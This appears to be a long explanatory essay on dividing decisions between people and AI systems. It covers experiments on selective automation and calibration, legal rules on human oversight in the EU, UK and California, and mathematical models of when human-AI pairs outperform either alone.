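They also predicted how accurate a division of cases would be if people received no AI advice. The machine would decide a slightly wider range of statements, and people would be told only that 57% of the statements they received were true. Predicted accuracy was 74.8%, so showing people the machine's probability for each statement would add only 0.3 points.

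The second stage tested these predictions in September 2024 with 2,000 new participants. In August, the researchers had listed the arrangements they would test in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, an amendment to their registered plan, so they couldn't choose favourable ones after seeing the results. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. Participants never saw the statements that the machine decided. The researchers calculated accuracy on those statements from the machine's calibrated probabilities.

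| Arrangement | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | not a separate test |
| People decide everything without AI advice | 67.3% (predicted) | 68.9% |
| People decide everything after seeing *x* | 73.5% (measured) | 72.3% |
| People decide everything after seeing one of three AI signals | 73.2% (predicted) | 72.5% |
| Selective automation, people see *x* | 75.1% (predicted) | 74.9% |
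| Selective automation, no AI advice | 74.8% (predicted) | 74.7% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people working without AI advice, who did better than predicted. This was probably because statements on which the machine was confident were also a little easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption that only the displayed probability matters. The main options still ranked as predicted. Selective automation was 1.6 points more accurate than the machine alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw its advice on every statement. The difference between giving people advice on their share of the statements and giving them none was 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

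These results support part of the case for partnership. If a law or a company's policy requires people to make every decision, they do much better with the machine's probability than without it, and a three-level signal works as well as the exact number. But when the machine is allowed to decide some cases alone, nearly all the benefit comes from dividing the cases between people and the machine.

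Better teamwork would not have added much either. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical model that combined each participant's stated probability with the machine's in the best way they could find. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation. This suggests that an employer with similar staff and a similar task could get most of the available gain from a routing rule, though a partnership might do better than the model if people knew things that their stated probabilities didn't convey.

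### Why people overruled the machine too often

Participants who saw a confident and accurate machine could have copied it. They might have failed to do so because they distrusted it or overrated their own information. There were clear signs of overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

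To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without AI advice to estimate how informative their own knowledge and searches were. They then compared how much weight people gave this information and the machine's probability with how much an ideal reasoner would give them. In a simple version of the model, an ideal reasoner with two independent sources gives each a weight of 1. The participants gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the machine's probability a weight of 0.8.

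Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a participant's own search favours "true" by odds of 3 to 1, and the machine favours "false" by 4 to 1. Together, they favour "false" by 4 to 3. But if she weighs the evidence as the participants did, she treats her own 3 to 1 as almost 6 to 1 and the machine's 4 to 1 as about 3 to 1, so she answers "true" with odds of nearly 2 to 1. If she gave the machine its proper weight but overrated her own search, she would still answer "true". If she corrected only the weight on her own search, she would see the odds as about even.

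The researchers estimate that removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy across the whole experiment by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2 for an ideal reasoner, while giving the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. An employer whose staff resembled these participants would therefore gain little by persuading them that the AI is reliable, because the staff would mainly need to learn how often they are wrong themselves.

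The employer could instead display exaggerated probabilities so that staff follow the machine more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that accuracy would be 74.7% if staff took these numbers at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned to discount them, slightly lower than if the employer had shown the machine's actual probabilities.

Professionals may make a different mistake. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment gave their own information a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26, so they neglected the AI without being overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that experts tend to know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs tend to overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Two groups are too few to establish that pattern. An employer would have to measure which mistake its own staff make before choosing a remedy, though either mistake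 can make it better to let the machine alone decide the cases where its confidence is high.

### The projection for a stronger machine

If *V*(*x*) stays the same when the machine changes, a new model requires no new experiment with people. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assign probabilities to 5,000 of the statements, with access to web search. They then combined these probabilities with the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024.

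| On the same 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing *x* | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from the division over the machine alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

(The last row comes from unrounded figures.) With GPT-4o, having people decide everything was slightly better than using the machine alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be 3.4 points worse, or 34 more errors in every 1,000 statements. A harmless rule that a human must make every decision could therefore start adding errors when the model changes, even if the rule and the staff stay the same.

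Under the best division, people would still decide almost one statement in seven, but they would add little. On the statements they decided, they would get about 5 more right per 100 than GPT-4o and only about 3 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger model's estimates are rarely close to 0.5, and most of the statements it would pass to people are near the edge of the range where people do better, so their advantage is small. An employer would have to decide whether 4 more correct answers per 1,000 statements justified paying people to judge 139 of them.

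One weakness of the projection is that the participants were amateurs who spent about 45 seconds on each statement. Professional fact-checkers might do better at every value of *x*, which would give people more of the cases and raise the gain from including them.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, which may be wrong. Participants in 2024 could search the web while GPT-4o could not, which probably explains some of their advantage on uncertain statements. GPT-5.6 Sol can read the same web pages, so when it remains uncertain after a search, people may find the answer less often than before. Even the estimated gain of 0.4 points would then be too high. Staff who knew that the new model was very good might also copy it more readily, so letting people decide every case would produce results closer to the model's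 own.

GPT-5.6 Sol is probably more accurate than its score, because some of the database answers it was graded against were faulty. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which it disagreed with the database, and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same share held for all its apparent errors, its error rate would be about 5% instead of 14%, though a sample of 20 is too small for a precise correction. Faulty answers also make the comparison with people less reliable, particularly on statements where the machine is uncertain, because those may be the ambiguous ones.

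These doubts affect the exact figures more than the direction of change. As a machine becomes more accurate and less often uncertain, there are fewer cases where a given person can improve on its results. Better staff, or information the machine lacks, could slow or reverse this trend in a particular job.

### When the machine is confident and wrong

Critics of selective automation worry that a machine may be most confident where its mistakes do the most harm. It might rate a scan as 95% likely to be normal because its training data didn't include the patient's rare disease, and if confident cases never reach a person, nobody will notice the mistake.

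Employers can partly address the problem of unreliable confidence scores by adjusting them against past results. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. If a machine is right 80% of the time when its raw score is 99%, its calibrated probability is 0.8. Any employer with records of past scores and correct answers can make this adjustment, and can repeat it as conditions slowly change.

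However, a machine whose confidence is calibrated on average can still be dangerously overconfident about a particular group of cases. Suppose it approves 1,000 insurance claims, each with a calibrated probability of 0.95, and 50 of the approvals are wrong. If 50 of the claims involve a new kind of policy, on which the machine is right only 60% of the time, those claims account for 20 of the 50 errors. The machine is right almost 97% of the time on the other 950 claims, so the overall figure of 95% is still accurate.

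If the insurer knows about the new policy, it can calibrate those claims separately, or send them all to people regardless of the machine's confidence. If it doesn't know, a random check of 100 claims would include on average about five with the new policy, with two errors among them, which is too few to reveal the problem. Sampling unusual claims more heavily would work better. A new product, a new form or a sudden change in the law is a good reason to return a whole class of cases to people until there are enough results to recalibrate the machine.

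Sending every confident case to a person is a much weaker safeguard than it seems. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure, so they would have been least careful with the confident errors the critics fear. And if reviewers got 90% of the 1,000 claims right, the insurer would have 50 more errors than if it left them all to the machine.

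Grove and Meehl answered an older form of this objection from clinicians, who feared that a formula developed elsewhere would not suit their own patients. They replied that the formula might lose some accuracy and still be more accurate than the clinicians, who had also developed their judgement elsewhere and might do no better at adapting it to the new patients. They advised clinics to have a clerk count the formula's correct and incorrect predictions, and to replace the formula if it failed.

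That advice works when the correct answer eventually becomes known. A hospital will eventually learn about many of the cancers it missed, but an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Without such results, nobody can calibrate the machine properly or show that a person would choose better. The objection is strongest for rare and serious cases with little feedback. An employer has reason to route those cases by their type and the harm a mistake could do, as well as by confidence.

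Low confidence can mislead too, because people may be just as weak as the machine on the cases where its confidence is low. The *V*(*x*) rule requires an employer to measure how well people do on the same cases, as well as the machine's confidence.

Even when the division is well measured, a machine makes the final decision for many people. If an employer used the best division for GPT-5.6 Sol, the machine would decide about 86 of every 100 cases alone. That may be acceptable when the cases are statements from Wikipedia. But a claimant may know something about her case that the machine was never given, and its confidence score cannot show that this information is missing. If she can appeal to a person with the power to change the result, her objection becomes another way to route the case to human review.

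## The case for a human final word even when the machine is more accurate

Suppose a delivery app suspends a courier for fraud because her phone showed her far from the restaurant where she said she was waiting. The app's software is right in 95% of such cases, and the company's staff would be right in 85%. If only accuracy mattered, the company should let the software decide. Those who favour a human final word think the courier still has a right to have a person decide. They argue that the company owes her reasons and a hearing, that someone must answer for the decision, that rules need exceptions, and that a single system repeats its mistakes on everyone it judges.

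Some of these arguments may not require a person to make the decision. The company could explain the suspension, let her appeal to a person, or compensate her for mistakes, while still letting the software decide most cases alone.

### Reasons and a hearing

The argument from dignity is that the company treats the courier like a faulty part if it suspends her without telling her why, even if it is right about the fraud. It would treat her as someone who can account for her own conduct if it gave its reasons and considered her answer, even when that answer would change nothing. She might reply that the restaurant had moved, or that her phone had lost its signal.

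In a real hearing, the company must disclose its actual grounds, let the courier respond, and change the result if her response is good. Automated systems have often failed this test. Green notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that people judged by such systems often receive no notice and no meaningful way to challenge the decision. But a current language model can read the courier's reply, check it against the delivery records and lift the suspension. A careful machine hearing might serve her better than a tired employee who skims her letter. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often be better than a right to a human one.

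In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a different reason for wanting a person to decide. They argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Jurors meet this standard because they could one day be defendants, but a program cannot go to prison or lose its livelihood. Unlike most arguments for human involvement, this one does not weaken as machines improve. It is most persuasive when a decision condemns someone, such as a criminal conviction or a dismissal for fraud, and much less so when an insurer works out a refund. Even in the courier's case, it only partly supports a human decider, since a salaried manager who will never ride for the app is not really open to the same judgment.

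### Someone who must answer

IBM's training manual barred computers from management decisions in 1979 because a program cannot pay damages or lose its job. But the company that runs the program can pay, and a court can make its directors explain why they chose the program. If the courier wants compensation, she needs a liable organisation, and the company has more money than the employee who approved her suspension.

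An employee who must defend a decision in person also has a reason to examine it. This works only if she has real control over the decision. If she approves hundreds of verdicts a day, naming her as the decision-maker may protect the managers who bought the system and set her workload. It would be more useful to name the executive who approved the system and make him defend its error rate.

A better reason for having many people make the decisions is that they can refuse. A government that wants to cut off benefits unlawfully needs the cooperation of thousands of officials, some of whom may object or tell a journalist. If software makes the decisions, the government needs only the few people who maintain the software. This could justify keeping officials in the process even if they make more mistakes than the software in normal times. Keeping them gives little protection, however, if officials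 who object lose their jobs.

### Exceptions to the rule

A rule such as "suspend any courier who reports a false location twice" is predictable and treats everyone alike, while a standard such as "suspend couriers who act dishonestly" lets the decision-maker consider the circumstances. Officials who apply policy to individuals, such as judges and social workers, have to be consistent and also consider each person's circumstances, and Green says there is no objectively correct balance between the two. He cites the view that treating an individual justly requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, because algorithms apply fixed rules and cannot adapt to a case their designers did not foresee.

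That description fits the risk scores of 2021 better than the models of 2026. If the courier writes that she reported the wrong location because she had stopped to help at an accident, a language model can recognize why that matters. The company must still decide whether to forgive her, and an exception would change what the rule means for the next courier who stops. Someone needs the authority to make that decision for the company. The argument therefore supports giving the courier a person to appeal to, but it does not require a person to decide the many cases where nobody asks for an exception.

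Discretion can also make decisions less fair. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

### One mistake, repeated

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a good applicant has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same software, her chance is one in ten. Each employer is as accurate as before, but the mistakes now fall on the same people. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that arbitrary decisions become a serious moral problem when they shut people out of opportunities on this scale.

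Human errors are also correlated, since many recruiters dislike the same gap in a CV. Shared errors are still a good reason not to have one system judge everyone. They are a weaker reason to add a person to each decision, because ten recruiters who defer to the same score will reject the same applicant. Employers could use different systems, or choose at random among applicants with similar scores, as Creel and Hellman suggested. They could also test the system for patterns that no single case reveals. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't require a person to make the decision.

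A repeated mistake is also easier to correct once someone has found it. If an appeal exposes a fault in the software, it can help everyone assessed with it, provided the employer has to repair the fault and reopen the other cases. A successful appeal against one recruiter helps only the applicant who made it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal version of the human final word is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if another law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let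 her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. In many commercial cases, therefore, Article 22 lets her appeal to a person after an automated decision.

The word "solely" also left a way around the rule. A company could let software make the decision and have an employee approve it. While the UK applied the GDPR, British regulators warned in guidance that Green quotes that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it".

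In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem involving two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights. SCHUFA said it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would have no duty to explain it.

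The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process, but it sets no threshold. If a bank's staff departed from the score in one case out of ten, a court would have to decide whether they still drew strongly on it.

In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. An automated credit assessment had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a phone contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company owes her reasons, this ruling gives her much of what she needs without requiring a human to make the decision.

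### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier systems, covers how companies build AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

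Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. Under Baum and Laux's test, a system with a human on the loop could comply. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

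The article also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. But a reviewer can know about the bias and still be subject to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises the bias. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether an override button exists than whether anyone would press it at the right time.

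These duties do not apply yet, because amendments in force since 27 July postponed them from the planned start in August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The first group includes employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

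The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but they let the Commission limit it for some products where other EU law offers at least equivalent protection. The EU also revised a separate duty to train staff in using AI. Employers must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

### Dismissal by an app

The EU rule that comes closest to requiring a human final word protects people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The rule covers self-employed workers as well as employees, and contains no exception for software that is more accurate than people.

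The directive also includes nearly all the alternatives to this rule. The courier would receive written reasons for her suspension by the day it took effect. She could discuss the facts with a contact person with the authority and training for the role, request a review, and receive a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision had infringed her rights, the company would have to correct it or compensate her, and take steps to prevent a repeat, possibly by changing the software or switching it off.

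Unlike Article 22, the right to an explanation and review also covers decisions that software only supports, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off. But software may still assign jobs and set the pay for each delivery without a human decision. The drafters required a human decision only where a worker could lose her livelihood. That limit seems sensible, though a courier who receives no good jobs for a month may be little better off than one whose account is closed.

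EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so on time, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, published in EUobserver on 3 December. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch had counted three (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth was probably Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

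Workers in the other countries have some protection in the meantime. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not adopted the directive by then, so the fine must rest on older law.

### Rules that rely on appeal

The United Kingdom kept Article 22's general restriction on decisions made by software alone when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations leave most kinds of significant decision to software alone, with stricter conditions when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act also counts a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, which makes a token signature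 less useful for avoiding these rules.

California also lets employers offer an appeal instead of a human decision. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal. If software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in such a decision, the employer must usually give people notice and a chance to opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with authority to overturn the result. For hiring, it can also avoid the opt-out by showing that the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision.

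An employer could comply with the California rules and still let a machine make nearly all its hiring decisions. The directive does not allow a platform to let a machine decide to close a courier's account, even if the platform offers an excellent appeal process.

### Green's objection

All of these rules depend on people being able to challenge a machine effectively. Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rely on abilities people mostly lack. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machine. He objected that a nominal human role can satisfy these restrictions, and that a person usually already makes the final decision in the most controversial systems, such as those used in courts and child welfare.

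Another 14 documents relied on human discretion, but Green cited evidence that people often follow bad advice and overrule good advice. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They generally said reviewers should have the power to disagree, understand the algorithm, and weigh its advice against other factors. Green responded that reviewers often use that power badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

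Green's deeper objection is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. The court has no reason to use scores unless they can improve sentences, which means changing some of them, and it then has to ask whether the scores are good enough.

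An Austrian employment agency praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the agency called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. Green argues that an agency expecting many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The guidance would be even worse for a very accurate machine, because reviewers could comply only by changing correct answers.

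Better reviewers would not fully answer him. A reviewer could correct every mistake in a facial recognition system used for mass surveillance, and the surveillance would still be unjust. By making the system more reliable, she might even make it harder to oppose.

### Justifying the system first

Green does not conclude that governments should remove people and let algorithms run alone. He wants an agency to show in writing, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the system was. For the rest, the right arrangement would depend on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs:

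| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would first test the arrangement with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it. It would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would continue to record how staff used the algorithm, including whether their overrides differed by race.

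The proposal makes the people who choose the system responsible for it, which addresses the argument about accountability better than having someone sign off on each case. It could also catch a repeated mistake before it affects anyone. It suits private employers less well, mainly because they have no city council to approve their software. The Platform Work Directive is a partial substitute. It requires companies to consult workers' representatives about substantial changes to their systems and to involve them in an evaluation at least every two years. Two years is a long interval, however, because a new model can turn human review from a small help into a source of errors.

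Approving a system in advance also does little for the courier whose phone lost its signal. A well-tested system will still make mistakes, and she needs a way to appeal the one that affected her.

### What a reviewer needs

People who want to strengthen human review can accept much of Green's evidence and reply that most reviewers have never had the authority, time or protection to do the job. The directive requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars companies from dismissing or disciplining them for doing their job. Companies must also provide "sufficient human resources", but the directive sets no minimum time for a case, so an employer could protect a reviewer from dismissal and still give her two minutes to decide whether a worker keeps their job.

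Green thinks some improvement is likely. He notes that asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's has helped in experiments. But he doubts whether any design can overcome the basic difficulty that employers adopt a machine because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to judge its predictions. Authority and protection let a reviewer act on a mistake she has noticed, but she often needs new information to notice it, which the courier may be able to supply.

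An appeal can therefore be more useful than a check on every case, even with the same reviewer. Suppose the app's software suspends 1,000 couriers, of whom 50 are innocent. A reviewer corrects half of the software's errors and wrongly reverses 10% of its correct decisions. If she reviews all 1,000 suspensions, she reinstates 25 innocent couriers and 95 dishonest ones, which adds 70 errors overall. If she instead reviews only appeals, and 40 innocent couriers and 60 dishonest ones file them, she reinstates 20 innocent couriers and 6 dishonest ones, which removes 14 errors overall. She should do better still if the innocent couriers also bring evidence.

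The full review can still be the right choice if wrongful suspensions are bad enough. It saves 5 more innocent couriers than the appeals do but reinstates 89 more dishonest ones, so it is better only if suspending an innocent courier is at least about 18 times as bad as keeping a dishonest one. Compared with no review at all, it is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension is at least about 4 times as bad. Someone who accepts the argument from dignity might want a human decision despite either tradeoff, but these figures show how large the tradeoff could be.

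Appeals also have drawbacks that the error count leaves out. A courier may lose two weeks' income while she waits for a reply, though the company could avoid this by keeping her account open until it has heard her appeal, unless she poses a danger. The larger problem, as Green notes, is that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal. If only 10 of the 50 innocent couriers appealed, along with the same 60 dishonest ones, the reviewer would reinstate 5 innocent couriers and 6 dishonest ones, and the gain in accuracy would disappear. The directive lets representatives request a review on a worker's behalf, which could help couriers who would otherwise give up.

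## When a human and a machine together can beat the better of the two

A doctor who reasoned perfectly would never do worse after seeing a machine's advice. Together they would beat either alone whenever each had information that should change the other's answer. But real pairs often do worse than the machine alone, so people must lose accuracy when they combine its advice with what they already know.

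Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is how much the advice would help an ideal reasoner who already knew everything the doctor knows. The loss from misuse is how much worse the doctor does with the advice than that ideal reasoner would. If the loss is larger than the value, even accurate advice makes her decisions worse. The machine's accuracy alone doesn't determine either amount, because a more accurate machine may have improved only at things the doctor already knew.

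### Counting a test result twice

Amin and colleagues study a misuse called correlation neglect, which means treating shared evidence as two independent pieces. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a blood test detects 70% of cases but also comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. Of 100,000 people, 70 sick and 999 healthy ones would test positive, so a patient with a positive result has only a 6.5% chance of being ill.

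A program then flags the same patient. If it used separate evidence of the same quality, such as a scan, her chance of being ill rises to 83%, because out of 100,000 people, about 49 sick ones and only 10 healthy ones would get both warnings. If the program read the same blood test, her chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes every flag as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83% in both cases, and may start treating a patient who is very probably healthy instead of ordering another test, as the doctor would have done without the program.

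Specialists make this mistake too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the experiment in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why advice sometimes made their judgments worse, because someone who made only that mistake would still benefit from advice, just less than she could. Overlooking the shared evidence, however, can leave her worse off than having no advice.

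### The two thresholds

Amin and colleagues treat all the useful information about a case as many small clues, some of which the doctor has and some the machine has. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the doctor already has. If the machine uses ten clues and the doctor has six of them, λ is 0.6.

In their model, the doctor and the machine each estimate a number, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital, and the aim is to keep the average squared error small. The precision of an estimate rises with the number of clues behind it. Let *g* be the precision of general knowledge before anyone looks at the patient, *d* the precision the doctor's clues add, and *m* the precision the machine's clues add. The average squared errors are then:

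doctor alone: 1/(*g* + *d*)

machine alone: 1/(*g* + *m*)

doctor with advice: 1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*², where *T* = *g* + *d* + *m*

The last line applies to a doctor who knows how precise each source is but forgets that the sources share clues. Its second term is the loss caused by this overlap, which is zero if the sources share no clues.

Comparing these errors gives two thresholds for the machine's capability. Advice starts to help the doctor when

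*m* > (*g* + *d*)(2λ − 1)

and the machine does better alone than the doctor does with its advice when

*m* > [*d* − 2λ*g* + √((*d* − 2λ*g*)² + 8λ*d*(*g* + *d*))] / 4λ

The doctor and machine together outperform the better of the two only between the two thresholds. As overlap grows, the first threshold rises and the second falls, until they meet at λ = 1/2 + *d*/(2(*g* + *d*)). With still more overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and the machine should take over as soon as it is more precise than the doctor.

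If *g* and *d* are both 1, the thresholds are:

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with advice is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.25) | never | *m* up to 2.56 | *m* above 2.56 |
| Intermediate (λ = 0.6) | *m* below 0.40 | *m* from 0.40 to 1.21 | *m* above 1.21 |
| High (λ = 0.85) | *m* below 1 | never | *m* above 1 |

A doctor and a program might share little information if the program analyses thousands of old records while the doctor examines the patient. Even a weak program then helps her, because most of what it contributes is new to her. They are likely to share much more if both read the same image.

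At intermediate overlap, the same doctor goes through all three stages as the machine improves. Her error alone is 0.5. Advice from a weak machine with *m* = 0.2 raises it slightly, to 0.504. When the machine is as precise as she is, its advice cuts her error to 0.467, lower than either's error alone. At *m* = 1.5 her error with advice falls further, to 0.433, but the machine alone now has an error of 0.400. A hospital that compared her only with her past results would see her improving and might not notice that she was now making the machine's answers worse.

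Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. They expect overlap to stay roughly constant across generations of AI, because a machine that draws more clues from the same pool picks up new and familiar ones in steady proportions. If so, each generation moves a workplace to the right along its row of the table.

### No free lunch

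If a hospital tries to avoid double counting by using a fixed rule to combine the doctor's estimate with the machine's, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident, the result will in some settings be less accurate than either alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes-or-no questions on which both sides give calibrated probabilities. Their proof covers any fixed rule that uses only those probabilities, unless it practically always follows the same side.

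A small example shows how this can happen. An assessor and a program each estimate the probability that an insurance claim is fraudulent:

| Claims | Assessor's estimate | Program's estimate | Actually fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 |
| 45 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

The human and the machine are both calibrated. Each gives 50 claims a 90% chance of fraud, and 45 of those are fraudulent. Each gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of those are fraudulent. Each alone classifies 75 claims correctly. A rule that follows the more confident side classifies all ten claims they disagree on as fraudulent and gets only 70 of the 100 right. Averaging the two estimates does no better.

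If the insurer had records of past disputes, it could see that disputed claims were honest. It would then treat them as honest and get 80 right, five more than either side alone. So the theorem rules out complementarity only when someone combines two sets of confidence scores without knowing how their errors are related. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining predictions either learn this relationship from data or rely on the predictions being independent, which nobody can guarantee when a person and a program have studied the same file.

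The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a side that is calibrated and completely certain. This suggests letting one side decide and having the other correct only obvious mistakes. An assessor who knows that a claimant's house burned down last week can safely overrule a program that treats it as still standing. But she has to be right whenever she feels certain, and the overconfident participants in the fact-checking experiment were often wrong when they felt certain.

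### When overruling the machine pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a more practical condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They also consider yes-or-no decisions, and assume that when the person and the machine agree, their shared answer stands. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the machine. An employer can check this version of the override condition by counting how many of her overrides were right.

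They applied their analysis to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the advice of a real or simulated AI, and then decided. In three studies, the pair was more accurate than either partner alone, and the clinicians had started out slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when clinicians kept their own answer against its advice, they were right only 39% to 49% of the time. So none of the seven is an example of people improving on a more accurate AI.

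In the four failures, clinicians resisted bad advice from the AI, but they also resisted so much good advice that they lost more than they gained. Those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, and those who had been wrong when the AI was right kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts suggest that the cause was resistance to good advice.

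### How far the model's assumptions hold

The prediction that automation wins depends on people's skills and habits staying the same while the machine improves. If the doctor learned which of the machine's clues she already had, she would stop counting them twice, and the machine alone would no longer beat the pair. But because they share many clues, the pair would gain little over the machine alone. In the intermediate example with *m* = 1.5, perfect use of the advice would cut her error from 0.433 to 0.397, barely below the machine's 0.400. Her skill may also decline if she relies on the machine, as may have happened to the colonoscopy doctors, and then the machine would overtake the pair sooner.

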